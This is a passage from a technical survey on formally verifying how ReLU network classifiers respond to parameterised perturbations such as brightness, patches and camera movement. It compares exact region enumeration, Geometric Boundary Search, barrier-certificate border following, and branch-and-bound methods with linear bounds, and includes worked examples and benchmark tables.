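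Sotoudeh and Thakur tested ExactLine on ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Along one line of encounters that differed only in the distance to the other aircraft, they found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a longer stretch of "weak left". A plot based on sampled points did not show it.

Another of their experiments, designed to measure how much each pixel contributes to a decision, amounts to a one-parameter perturbation of photographs. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they followed the line from an all-black image to the photograph, which multiplies every pixel by the same factor between 0 and 1. For three image classifiers of increasing size, the lines averaged about 2,580, 3,580 and 14,060 linear pieces, excluding some outliers. In a later paper, they reported that 100 lines took 21, 183 and 616 seconds on a desktop processor, or about six seconds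 per line for the largest network. Comparing the scores on each piece would turn such a partition into a complete map of CR and MR intervals. Exact enumeration with one parameter is therefore practical even for image classifiers of moderate size.

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends the method to two dimensions, which *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) had also considered. The SyReNN tool stores each region as a polygon, using an ordered list of its corners. If a unit's weighted sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, the tool finds the two points on the polygon's edges where the sum is zero and cuts the polygon between them. The same operation can cut a mixed region along the line where two scores are equal.

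Sotoudeh and Thakur compared SyReNN with DeepPoly, a tool that computes bounds, on eight two-dimensional slices of the ACAS Xu input space. SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces per slice and took 10 to 13 seconds. DeepPoly gave no conclusive result on a whole slice, so they ran it on a grid of boxes. A 25 by 25 grid took 8 to 10 seconds but left most of the interesting area undecided, while a 100 by 100 grid took 128 to 153 seconds and still gave only an approximate border.

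SyReNN is limited to two dimensions because of how it stores regions. It stores a polygon as a list of corners in which consecutive corners form an edge, so the list contains all the information needed for a cut. Sotoudeh and Thakur knew of no equally compact description for higher dimensions, and when they tried to keep track of all the faces, the overhead was too large.

Rounding also makes the results slightly inexact. If a program stores a region as a list of corners, a rounding error moves a corner a little. If it stores the region as inequalities, as the breadth-first search does, a small error in a boundary's slope shifts the boundary by an amount that grows with distance along it. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest exact fractions or a second pass at higher precision for users who need a perfectly precise result.

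### Enumeration by November 2026

Three recent tools list the inequalities of every region for networks with more than two inputs: Reachable Polyhedral Marching (2025), Relucent (2026) and Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues extended to networks with several layers in 2026. Hyperlyve combines the two older approaches by crossing faces to find neighbouring regions, one layer at a time.

The program first enumerates the regions that the first layer creates. Each region becomes a separate problem for the second layer, and so on, which produces a tree of regions. No region extends from one branch into another, so processor cores can work on different branches without sharing a list of visited regions. Within a branch, each unit of the current layer has one flat boundary, so two patterns that differ in one unit always share a face if both occur. The problem of the skipped region from 2 to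 3 therefore cannot arise.

Hyperlyve also finds faces differently. It passes a region's inequalities to Quickhull, a geometric algorithm that returns all the faces and corners together, instead of testing units one by one. The program then crosses only these faces and flips every unit whose boundary coincides with the face it crosses. Yarbrough and colleagues expect Quickhull to beat LPs when there are few inputs but to lose this advantage as the number grows. The program ignores any region too thin to contain a ball of a small fixed radius, so the enumeration is exact only down to that tolerance.

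The table shows their timings in seconds on a 64-core processor, with a limit of one hour.

| Network | Regions | Inputs | Layers × units | Hyperlyve | Relucent | Reachable Polyhedral Marching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 236 | 1 | 5 × 128 | 4.6 | 105.2 | 2.7 |
| TaxiNet | 280,217 | 2 | 7 layers, 1,064 units | 77.6 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Lorenz | 8,222 | 3 | 2 × 24 | 4.8 | 19.8 | wrong result |
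| Stanford Bunny | 31,168 | 3 | 3 × 16 | 5.2 | 71.5 | 97.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 39,835 | 5 | 6 × 50 | 8.0 | 1,212.3 | 350.2 |
| SIS6 | 284 | 6 | 3 × 8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | wrong result |
| LunarLander | 734 | 8 | 2 × 64 | 4.6 | 36.5 | 3.8 |
| Rejoin | 6,370,164 | 8 | 2 × 256 | 940.2 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

On the largest problem, Hyperlyve listed 6.37 million regions in under 16 minutes, while the two older tools both reached the time limit. Yarbrough and colleagues describe Hyperlyve as more than 150 times faster than competing tools, but among the runs that finished, it was that much faster only than Relucent on ACAS Xu. On that network, it was about 44 times faster than Reachable Polyhedral Marching. On each of the three networks with fewer than 1,000 regions, one of the two older tools was faster than Hyperlyve.

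The two wrong results come from networks that are not in general position, because many of their boundaries pass through the same point. This matters for image perturbations because pixels with equal grey levels also violate general position.

For networks with few inputs, the timings suggest that Woods and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that listing all the regions is generally infeasible even for small networks. But most of the test networks come from control problems, such as landing a spacecraft, and none is an image classifier. The closest is TaxiNet, which comes from research on image-based controllers and, like a map of brightness against patch density, has two inputs.

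Hyperlyve processed about 3,600 regions per second on TaxiNet, which allows a rough estimate of how long images would take at a similar speed. For Munakata and colleagues' smallest combined network, with 1,668 units and two parameters, the single-layer estimate N²/2 gives about 1.4 million regions, which would take between six and seven minutes. Their largest classifier has 14,824 units of its own, and with the perturbation layers the estimate rises to about 134 million regions, which would take about ten hours for a single image. Both times could be too low, because each region of a larger network takes longer to process, or too high, because many perturbation units switch together or never switch.

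Munakata and colleagues had no such tool, and their breadth-first search did not run fully in parallel. It often reached its two-hour limit even with their smallest classifiers, so they developed a second search that visits only some of the regions.

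## Following only the outermost boundary

Most regions in a full map lie well inside a CR or MR area and only duplicate their neighbours' results. An engineer mainly needs to know how far a perturbation can go before the label first changes, and which combinations of perturbations shorten that distance. The border between the two areas shows both. Munakata and colleagues therefore argue that finding a classifier's weaknesses doesn't require listing every region. They look instead for what they call the outermost CR boundary.

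The saving can be large because the border has one dimension fewer than the parameter space. In a two-parameter map, 1,000 units in a single layer create about 500,000 regions, but a straight line crosses at most 1,001 of them. A gently bending border should also cross only a small share of the regions. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying ReLU networks to the number of relevant regions and how the border's flat pieces fit together.

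### Reachable borders and enclaves

Munakata and colleagues define an outermost CR boundary as a set of perturbation regions that meets three conditions:

- A path through CR regions leads from the origin to every region in the set.
- Every region in the set contains both settings that keep the label and settings that change it.
- One of the regions contains the farthest setting from the origin that such a path can reach.

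In the two-pixel example, the label changes at θ = 0.1 and changes back at 0.7. Only the border at 0.1 is reachable, because any path to 0.7 crosses the MR interval. The outermost boundary therefore leaves out the CR interval from 0.7 to 1, although it is the longer of the two CR intervals. This omission may not matter to an engineer, since the picture is almost black there.

A path that keeps the reference label cannot get past a stretch of changed labels when there is only one parameter, but it may be able to go around when there are two or more. If it can, the changed labels form an enclave, a pocket surrounded by settings that keep the reference label.

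A small extension of the example produces one. Suppose the image has a third pixel, black at first, and a patch of density φ gives it the value φ after the darkening. If f₁ gains φ as well, label 1 wins when

φ > θ − 0.1 for θ up to 0.4, and φ > 0.7 − θ for θ between 0.4 and 0.8,

and it always wins beyond 0.8. With both parameters running from 0 to 1, the MR area is a triangle with corners at (0.1, 0), (0.7, 0) and (0.4, 0.3), where θ comes first. It covers 9% of Θ. Darkening without a patch still changes the label between 0.1 and 0.7, but a path can now pass above the triangle and reach every other setting.

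The farthest reachable setting is then the opposite corner, (1, 1). No border runs through that corner, so the map has no outermost boundary. If Θ is a box with the origin at one corner, the third condition can fail only in this way, because from any other setting inside the reachable CR area, slightly increasing one of the parameters leads farther out without changing the label.

The definition allows sets other than the full outermost boundary. The set can include the border of an enclave, because that border can meet the first two conditions. A single region that contains the farthest setting can also meet all three conditions, even if the outermost boundary continues through hundreds of other regions.

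### How Geometric Boundary Search works

Munakata and colleagues developed Geometric Boundary Search (GBS) for this problem. It moves between neighbouring activation regions and tests them as the breadth-first search does, but differs in which faces it crosses. It first moves away from the origin along a line, apparently the diagonal of Θ from the origin to the opposite corner, until it meets a border. It then follows the border sideways.

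Each entry in the queue consists of an activation pattern, a status (searching or following) and a distance along the line. The program always takes the entry with the largest distance, whereas GeoCert, by Jordan and colleagues, starts with the nearest face. GeoCert's distance guarantees the label for every closer image, but the farthest border gives no such guarantee because enclaves may lie on the near side of it.

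What GBS does next depends on its status and on the region it has just tested.

| Region | While searching | While following |
|---|---|---|
| CR | continue to the neighbours | go no further |
| Mixed | record it and switch to following | record it and continue to the neighbours |
| MR | go no further | go no further |

The one exception is that the program returns to searching if, while following a border, it finds that the line leaves the current region farther out than the distance in the queue entry. This gets it past an enclave that lies on the line. It follows the enclave's border until it meets the line again on the far side, then continues outwards to the next border.

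The pseudocode is ambiguous about how to treat CR regions beside the line that are still queued when the search meets a border. If they also switch to following mode, the program tests them and goes no further in that direction. If they stay in searching mode, the program later explores every CR region it can reach, and the method would save much less work.

Run literally on the original two-pixel example, the program also searches too far. The first region, from 0 to 0.4, is mixed, so the program records it and crosses the face at 0.4. But the label has already changed at 0.1, so this face is past that border. The next region, from 0.4 to 0.8, is mixed because of the border at 0.7, so the program records it too, although no path through CR settings leads there.

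An extra pixel with the value 0.2 that neither score uses would prevent this. Its unit switches at 0.2, which makes the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 a separate MR region, and the search stops there. All the verdicts are correct either way, but the list of border regions depends on how finely the network divides Θ. The problem should be rarer in real networks, whose regions are much smaller.

### When the search is complete

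Munakata and colleagues state that GBS is sound and "conditionally complete". It is sound because its CR and MR verdicts are correct for every region it explores. It is complete only if an outermost boundary exists and separates the origin of Θ from the opposite corner. In that case, GBS always explores this boundary. Otherwise, it can miss borders, including those of enclaves.

The triangle is an example of the second case. Label 1 leads by at least 0.1 everywhere on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so a search along the diagonal finds no change of label. Darkening alone changes the label over more than half of its range, but an engineer who searched only the diagonal might conclude that darkening is harmless.

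Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only the outer boundary. In the 2022 preprint, Munakata and colleagues acknowledge that some regions inside it may not be CR. Certifying the whole area between the origin and the boundary as safe therefore requires a separate proof.

How much this matters depends on how common enclaves are, and the closest evidence is indirect. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes in the decision regions of six photo classifiers. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to span the loop with a surface of images that all had that label. Whenever a point on the surface had another label, they moved it until its label matched. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, though they checked the labels only at sampled points.

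This is evidence against holes in the space of all images, but the points on a map of brightness against patch density are fixed. The surfaces before repair are a better comparison, because each was a fixed two-parameter blend of four images. Depending on the classifier, between 58.5% and 93.5% of these blends contained at least one sampled image with a different label. Some of the regions where the label changed may have reached the edge of the blend, in which case they were not enclaves. Blending four photographs also changes an image more drastically than darkening it does.

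### Border following for barrier certificates

Researchers in control engineering follow borders to prove that a machine stays safe. A barrier certificate is a function h of the machine's state that is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. It proves safety if the machine can never leave the set where h ≥ 0. Checking this requires looking only at the border of that set, where h = 0. If h is a ReLU network, only the activation regions that this border crosses need to be checked.

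In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) draw a line from a safe state to an unsafe one, find a region where h changes sign, and search along the border from there. For a network with eight inputs and four layers of 16 units, they found 3,984 border regions and finished verification in 22.4 seconds. An earlier exact method, which had to enumerate the eight-dimensional input space, did not finish within three hours.

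Zhang and colleagues also penalised differences between the activation patterns along the border during training, to make the border simpler. In a spacecraft rendezvous problem with six inputs, this reduced the number of border regions from more than 6,000 to 627, and the certificate still covered as much of the safe region.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, call their version boundary propagation. They take one state where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halve the segment between them until they can identify a first border region. A linear program then checks whether the border passes through each face of that region, and the search crosses only the faces where it does.

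This avoids the mistake GBS makes in the two-pixel example. The border at 0.1 does not touch the face at 0.4, so boundary propagation would stop after one region. With more than two labels, the check would take one LP per rival label, because the border consists of settings where the reference label's score equals the highest rival score.

Ren and colleagues counted the regions that a border crosses in networks with two inputs and one hidden layer, and their counts confirm that it crosses few. The table compares these counts with the total number of regions in the plane, calculated by assuming that the units are in general position.

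| Units | Regions on the border | Regions in the plane | Time to list the border (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48 | 529 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 98 | 2,081 | 27.5 |
| 96 | 146 | 4,657 | 92.9 |
| 128 | 188 | 8,257 | 204.6 |

The border count grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, while the total grows with the square of the number of units. The time rises much faster than the border count, by a factor of 56 from the first row to the last, because each region requires solving more and larger LPs. The advantage also shrinks as inputs are added. With six inputs and 20 units, the border crossed 7,087 of at most 60,460 regions, and listing them took more than five hours.

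Visiting fewer regions does not guarantee a shorter run either. Hyperlyve listed every region of the two-input TaxiNet network in less time than boundary propagation took to find the 188 border regions in the last row, although Hyperlyve ran on a more powerful machine.

Boundary propagation finds every border region if the border is connected. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) constructs a small network whose border is not connected. It gives one label to points with x₁ + x₂ > 2 or x₁ + x₂ < −4, and a different label to the strip in between. The border is therefore two parallel lines, and propagation that starts on one never reaches the other.

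The assumption does less harm in control problems than it would in a map of a classifier. Ren and colleagues note that one connected part of the positive set is enough to prove safety if that part meets all the requirements for a certificate. In a map of a classifier, an undiscovered enclave is a set of conditions under which the classifier gives a different answer. GBS has an advantage here because its line can lead it from the border of an enclave to a separate border farther out.

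### The 2023 experiment

Munakata and colleagues tested GBS on classifiers trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format. From each dataset, they took ten images that had not been used for training. They tested each image with three pairs of perturbations (brightness and a patch, translation and a patch, and translation and brightness), which gives 60 runs per network size. The classifiers had between 100 and 14,824 units, plus the 1,568 in the perturbation layers. Each run had four processor threads, 30 GiB of memory and a limit of two hours.

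| Method | Classifier units | Only robust regions found | Non-robust region found | Timed out | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | 100 | 13 | 22 | 25 | 0 |
| Full enumeration | 200 | 11 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| GBS for labels | 100 | 16 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| GBS for labels | 200 | 17 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GBS for labels | 400 | 14 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| GBS for labels | 800 | 17 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
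| GBS for labels | 2,028 | 16 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| GBS for labels | 14,824 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Full enumeration failed to finish 25 of 60 runs with the smallest classifiers and 34 of 60 with the next size up. GBS finished every run on networks with up to 2,028 units. With 14,824 units, it ran out of memory in 56 of 60 runs and finished the other four without finding a change of label, so it never followed a border to its end in a network of that size.

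The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of following the border, because the full enumeration also tested whether the pixels behind the decision stayed the same, while this version of GBS tested only the label.

Munakata and colleagues report that the median time grew exponentially with the number of units for every method. For the label search, the growth cannot have been very fast. If the time doubled with every 100 extra units, a run that took one second with 100 units would take about a week with 2,028, but all 60 runs finished within two hours.

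The networks also differ in depth and structure, not only in size. The four smallest average 50 units per layer, so those with more units also have more layers, from two layers at 100 units to 16 at 800. Depth could therefore account for some of the growth. The two largest are convolutional networks.

The preprint reports that, among runs that finished, the running time for each network size correlated strongly with the number of regions explored, and especially with the number of times the program checked whether a unit switches on a face. Faster face checks, like those in the enumerators of 2026, would therefore speed up GBS too.

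The sample is large enough to show that GBS is faster on these networks, since a difference of 25 timeouts to none on the same images is unlikely to be chance. But it is too small to estimate failure rates reliably, because the 60 runs at each size are not independent. They use only 20 images and two trained networks, one per dataset. The label changed in 43 to 46 runs at each size up to 2,028 units, but this count also depends on the perturbation ranges Munakata and colleagues chose.

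The results do not show how often GBS misses an enclave. With 100 units, GBS found only CR regions in 16 runs, three more than full enumeration did. In those three runs, the enumeration may have timed out, found a failure of the pixel property, or found a label change that GBS missed. Full enumeration finished 61 runs across the two smallest sizes. Comparing those maps with the GBS results region by region would have answered the question, but the published results do not include this comparison.

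Munakata and colleagues conclude that GBS is not yet practical for networks on the scale of VGG16, a widely used image classifier. The 2022 version also did not support max-pooling, a common layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. Where activation regions are densest in the parameter space, the researchers suggest replacing exact regions with approximate bounds on the units.

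## Splitting the parameter space into boxes with guaranteed bounds

Exact methods have to follow the network's activation regions, however many there are. A program can avoid this by dividing the parameter space into its own pieces, usually boxes, and computing guaranteed bounds on the scores in each one. If the bounds are tight enough, the program can reach a verdict on a box in one step, even when the box contains thousands of activation regions.

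With two labels, the limits apply to the margin, which is the reference score minus the rival's score. Suppose the program has found numbers L and U such that the margin lies between L and U at every setting in the box. It then files the box as follows:

- If L is above zero, the reference label wins everywhere and the box is CR.
- If U is below zero, the rival wins everywhere and the box is MR.
- Otherwise the box is undecided, and the program cuts it in half and tests both halves.

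The program stops cutting when a box reaches a set minimum size and reports whatever is left as unknown.

Luc Jaulin and Éric Walter described this procedure in 1993 as "set inversion via interval analysis". They used it to find all the parameter values of a model that agree with measurements of limited accuracy, which is also a preimage problem. Researchers in neural network verification usually call this combination of bounding and splitting "branch and bound".

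### Interval arithmetic on the two-pixel example

The simplest way to compute limits is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. On the box [0, 0.08], the brighter pixel in the darkening example lies between 0.72 and 0.8 and the other between 0.32 and 0.4. The score f₁ = 2b + 0.1 is then between 0.74 and 0.9, and f₂ = a is between 0.72 and 0.8. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.74 − 0.8 = −0.06, so the box stays undecided even though label 1 wins throughout it.

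The bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of f₁, which occurs at θ = 0.08, with the highest value of f₂, which occurs at θ = 0. Smaller boxes reduce the error.

| Box | f₁ | f₂ | Lower limit on the margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.08 | 0.74 to 0.9 | 0.72 to 0.8 | −0.06 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.04 | 0.82 to 0.9 | 0.76 to 0.8 | 0.02 | CR |
| 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.76 | −0.02 | undecided |
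| 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.02 | CR |
| 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0 | undecided |

In this part of the parameter space, the lower limit equals the true minimum minus the width of the box. The program can therefore certify a box as CR only if the box is farther from the border at 0.1 than it is wide.

If the program starts with the whole range [0, 1] and stops at a width of 1/32, it tests 27 boxes. It certifies [0, 0.0625] and [0.71875, 1] as CR and [0.15625, 0.6875] as MR. These intervals cover 86% of the true CR set and 89% of the true MR set. Four boxes remain undecided, but only two of them contain a border.

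Covering the border takes more boxes as the number of parameters grows. With one parameter, the border consists of separate points, and each point lies in one small box. With two parameters, a border that runs across the whole map passes through at least 32 boxes of width 1/32, and with three it passes through about 1,000. Halving the minimum width doubles the number of border boxes in two dimensions and quadruples it in three.

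### A guaranteed range for the size of the CR set

The box map also gives lower and upper bounds on the size of the CR set. In the example, the certified CR boxes fill 34.4% of Θ and the certified MR boxes fill 53.1%, so the CR set must fill between 34.4% and 46.9%. Its true share is 40%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute such a range when some inputs are more likely than others. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, so the probability of a box has a simple formula. Their program sorts boxes into safe, unsafe and unknown, then repeatedly splits the most probable unknown box until the total probability of the unknown boxes falls below a chosen threshold. For a camera, this would concentrate the work on common lighting conditions.

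To choose where to cut a box, the program runs the network on random points in it, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's cuts tend to follow the border between safe and unsafe points, which leaves large boxes on either side. The program uses the random points only to choose cuts, and still bases every verdict on a guaranteed bound. Li and colleagues report that this is up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound.

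They argue that the program always finishes, because the unknown volume shrinks towards zero as the boxes get smaller. The argument requires the border to have zero volume, which a ReLU network does not guarantee. If the constant in f₁ were 0 instead of 0.1, both scores would be zero for every θ from 0.8 to 1, and the strict tests above could not settle that interval however finely it was split.

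### Linear bounds that keep the parameter

Interval arithmetic loses information because it turns each score into a range before comparing the two. On [0, 0.08], both units are on, so the program can subtract the scores as functions of θ:

(0.9 − 2θ) − (0.8 − θ) = 0.1 − θ.

This is at least 0.02 throughout the box, which settles the whole box without a cut.

CROWN, a method from 2018, extends this idea to boxes in which some units switch. If a unit's weighted sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the method encloses the unit between two straight lines:

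αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. Units that stay on or off need no approximation. The program starts from the margin and works backwards through the layers, replacing each switching unit with one of its two lines, until only a linear function of θ remains. For an upper limit on the margin, it uses the upper line if the unit raises the margin and the lower line if the unit reduces it.

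On the box [0.3, 0.5], for example, the second pixel reaches black at θ = 0.4. Its weighted sum, 0.4 − θ, ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so its upper line is 0.25 − 0.5θ. The margin is then at most

2(0.25 − 0.5θ) + 0.1 − (0.8 − θ) = −0.2,

and the box is MR. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of exactly zero and leaves the same box undecided.

These lines fit less well as the range of z widens, and the errors build up from layer to layer, so boxes still have to be split when they are large or the network is deep. Every value of α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can also adjust α for each unit to tighten the result.

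### Inner and outer approximations

A linear bound can certify part of a box even if it cannot settle all of it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes a lower bound on the reference label's lead over each rival. The settings where all these bounds are at least zero form a polytope in which no rival is ahead. The polytopes from all the boxes form an inner approximation of the preimage. Upper bounds give an outer approximation, which contains every setting that keeps the label. Apart from ties, the inner approximation is therefore CR, and everything outside the outer approximation is MR.

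In the two-pixel example, the box [0, 0.2] is mixed, but the margin is exactly 0.1 − θ throughout it. Both approximations therefore end at θ = 0.1, so the program settles the box without splitting it.

With more than two labels, bounding each rival separately is enough to prove CR but can miss MR. In the three-label example, the interval from θ = 0.4 to θ = 0.8 is MR, but label 2's lead falls to −0.1 at one end and label 3's is −0.2 at the other, so neither wins throughout. If the program keeps only each rival's lowest lead, the box stays undecided. The program has to cut at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65 before every piece has one rival that wins throughout it.

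The outer approximation avoids these cuts because it combines the comparisons. A setting can keep the reference label only if 0.7 − θ ≤ 0 and θ − 0.6 ≤ 0. No θ is both at least 0.7 and at most 0.6, so the outer approximation is empty and the whole box is MR. This is the LP test for MR with bounds in place of exact scores. In a large network, loose bounds can still leave the outer approximation of an MR box non-empty until the boxes are small enough.

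### PREMAP's results

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP mainly on small networks with few inputs, so the results are relevant to maps of perturbation parameters. They stopped each run at a target coverage, which for the first two tasks in the table was 90% of the preimage's volume for the inner approximation and 110% for the outer one. For the other three tasks, the targets were 75% and 125%. The last three rows show the largest input range for each task.

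| Task | Hidden units | Inner polytopes | Inner coverage | Time (s) | Outer coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking lot | 2 × 10 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 | 108.1% | 1.1 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (average of nine networks) | not listed here | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 | 104.1% | 1.0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 × 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 | 124.6% | 11.5 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 | 124.9% | 72.3 |
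| Rejoining a formation of aircraft | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 589.9 | 124.4% | 41.5 |

An exact method from 2020 took an average of 53 minutes on the parking network. That comparison overstates the benefit of approximation, because the network has only two inputs and 20 units, or about 200 activation regions by the single-layer estimate. Hyperlyve listed 280,217 regions of a larger two-input network in 78 seconds. Approximation has a clearer advantage on the last task, where PREMAP described three quarters of the preimage with 677 polytopes. Hyperlyve found 6.37 million regions in a network of the same shape, although the two may not have used the same input range.

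The number of polytopes can rise sharply as the target approaches 100%, as it does for the formation network. Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by choosing cuts better. Their program tries a cut along each input and measures how close random points come to satisfying the resulting bounds. Compared with a rule that counts only the points already inside the approximation, this halved the average time for inner approximations of the control networks.

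The same outer coverage can certify very different shares of the MR set, depending on how much of Θ keeps the reference label. If the label holds on 80% of Θ, an outer approximation with 125% coverage can fill all of Θ and certify no MR region. If the label holds on half of Θ, the same coverage certifies 37.5% of Θ as MR, which is three quarters of the true MR set. A useful target for MR therefore has to be defined relative to the volume of the MR set itself.

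PREMAP proves its polytopes correct but estimates their volumes and coverage by sampling. In one test on an MNIST digit, every pixel could change by up to 0.04. The competition tool α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported two polytopes with 100% coverage after 3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues add that this coverage figure holds only up to sampling error. It therefore does not prove that the label holds everywhere, because sampling could miss a small uncovered region.

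### The 2025 successor and the choice of cuts

With many inputs, cutting each one becomes impractical. PREMAP can instead cut a box where a chosen ReLU unit switches, which removes that unit's approximation error from both halves. Even so, when all 16 pixels of a 4 × 4 patch in the centre of an MNIST image could take any value, the inner approximation covered only 43% of the preimage after 514 seconds.

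Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) improved this second way of cutting in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. Their program, PREMAP2, picks the units whose approximation error matters most, uses each cut to tighten the limits on earlier and later layers, and draws new sample points when a piece has too few left. They tested it on 32 × 32 images of traffic signs with randomly placed patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. The table shows how often each tool reached 90% inner coverage within ten minutes.

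| Tool | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| ProbSpec, which cuts only the inputs | 29% | 13% |

In these tests, every pixel in the patch could take any colour, independently of the others. A patch with a single density parameter is a far smaller problem and may be best cut in a different way. On the formation task, PREMAP2 reached an inner coverage of 46.5% in about ten minutes by cutting at units. The original PREMAP had reached 75% on the same input range in 183 seconds by cutting the inputs, though on different hardware. Zhang and colleagues also recommend cutting the inputs when there are few of them, as is normal for a map of brightness against patch density.

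Björklund and colleagues produced a nearly complete map for an outlier-detection network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units. Computing an inner approximation of the normal region took 6.9 seconds, and computing an outer one took 2.9 seconds. The two approximations divide the plane into certified normal points, certified outliers and an undecided strip between them, just as a perturbation map divides Θ into CR, MR and unknown.

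### Rotations and camera movements

Linear bounds can also handle perturbations that are not piecewise linear. The program encloses each pixel's value between linear functions of the parameter and passes these to a network verifier. Balunović and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 with DeepG, which computes such bounds for rotations and other movements within the image plane. Batten and colleagues tightened the bounds in 2024 by using several line segments per pixel. Durand and colleagues extended that method to camera movements, assuming the camera is viewing a flat object such as a road sign.

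Their program first fits a line to sampled values of a pixel. The line may cross the true curve between samples, so it is not yet a valid bound. The program then calculates a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. It uses this constant to find the largest possible violation, to within a chosen tolerance, and shifts the line by that amount.

The pixel with value cos θ from the earlier rotation example shows how this works. Between 0° and 10°, a line through the two endpoints lies below the curve, so it has to move up to become an upper bound. The gap is zero at both ends and 0.0038 at 5°, and it changes by at most 0.087 per radian. On each half of the interval, the gap can therefore be no larger than

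0.0038/2 + 0.087 × 0.0873/2 ≈ 0.0057,

where 0.0873 is the width of the half in radians. With a tolerance of 0.002, the program can stop here and move the line up by 0.0058. The new line is a proven upper bound for every angle in the range, including those it never sampled.

Durand and colleagues' improvements cut the average verification time for a 5° rotation of a CIFAR-10 image from 910 to 99 seconds. They then tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The table shows the percentage of images for which they proved that the correct label holds over the whole range.

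| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Shift along x, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Shift along y, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Shift along z, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and shifts along y did best on CIFAR-10. In this setup, these transformations only rotate or shear the image, and ordinary training often includes rotations and shears.

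As with any failed proof, the zeros for traffic signs do not show that the label changes, and 178 of the runs on these models timed out. The competition's three traffic-sign models classify between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly, so low accuracy does not fully explain the zeros. The models are also unusual because they are binarized networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1. The results stayed the same when Durand and colleagues filled the black borders around the moved image with reflected image content, so the borders do not seem to explain the zeros.

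A classifier for informing pilots whether a runway is visible did little better. The proofs succeeded for 16% of test images with camera shifts of 10 cm and for 1% with rotations of 1°. Its developers had not trained it for robustness.

Each of these proofs treats the whole range of movement as a single box. Durand and colleagues note that dividing the range is the usual remedy for large movements, so a box map using the same bounds could exceed their success rates.

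### Growing one large robust region

An engineer who needs only the CR region around the original image can avoid mapping most of the parameter space. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, take this approach for changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. Their program, VeeP, certifies the range piece by piece, moving outwards from the original image. After each attempt, it predicts the best size for the next piece from the verifier's running time and how clearly the proof succeeded or failed.

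The two-pixel example shows why the size of the pieces matters. With interval arithmetic, the largest piece the program can certify next covers just under half the remaining distance to the border at 0.1. Six pieces chosen this way reach about 0.098, whereas equal pieces of 0.001 would need 98 proofs. Branch and bound starts with pieces that are too large and spends time on failed proofs.

With a 90-minute limit, VeeP certified on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable range and took 29 minutes. Branch and bound certified 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting into equal pieces certified 73% in 62 minutes. The tests included AlexNet on ImageNet and residual networks on CIFAR-10. When a proof fails on a piece of the minimum size, VeeP treats the label as changing there and stops. This does not affect the certified range, but it is not an MR certificate. In the two-pixel example, VeeP would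 also miss the second CR interval, which starts at 0.7.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses balls instead of boxes. A ball contains all points within a certain distance of its centre. The method uses mixed-integer programming, with an on/off variable for each ReLU unit, to find the point nearest the centre that violates the required property. The distance to that point is the radius of the largest valid ball around that centre. One version moves the centre away from nearby borders until the ball touches at least two of them. Another collects many balls to cover a region of any shape, including one made of separate parts.

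The same calculation could produce MR regions if the program searched for the nearest setting that keeps the label. In the two-pixel example, settings that keep the label come arbitrarily close to 0.1 and 0.7, which are both 0.3 from a centre at θ = 0.4, so a single ball would cover the entire MR interval.

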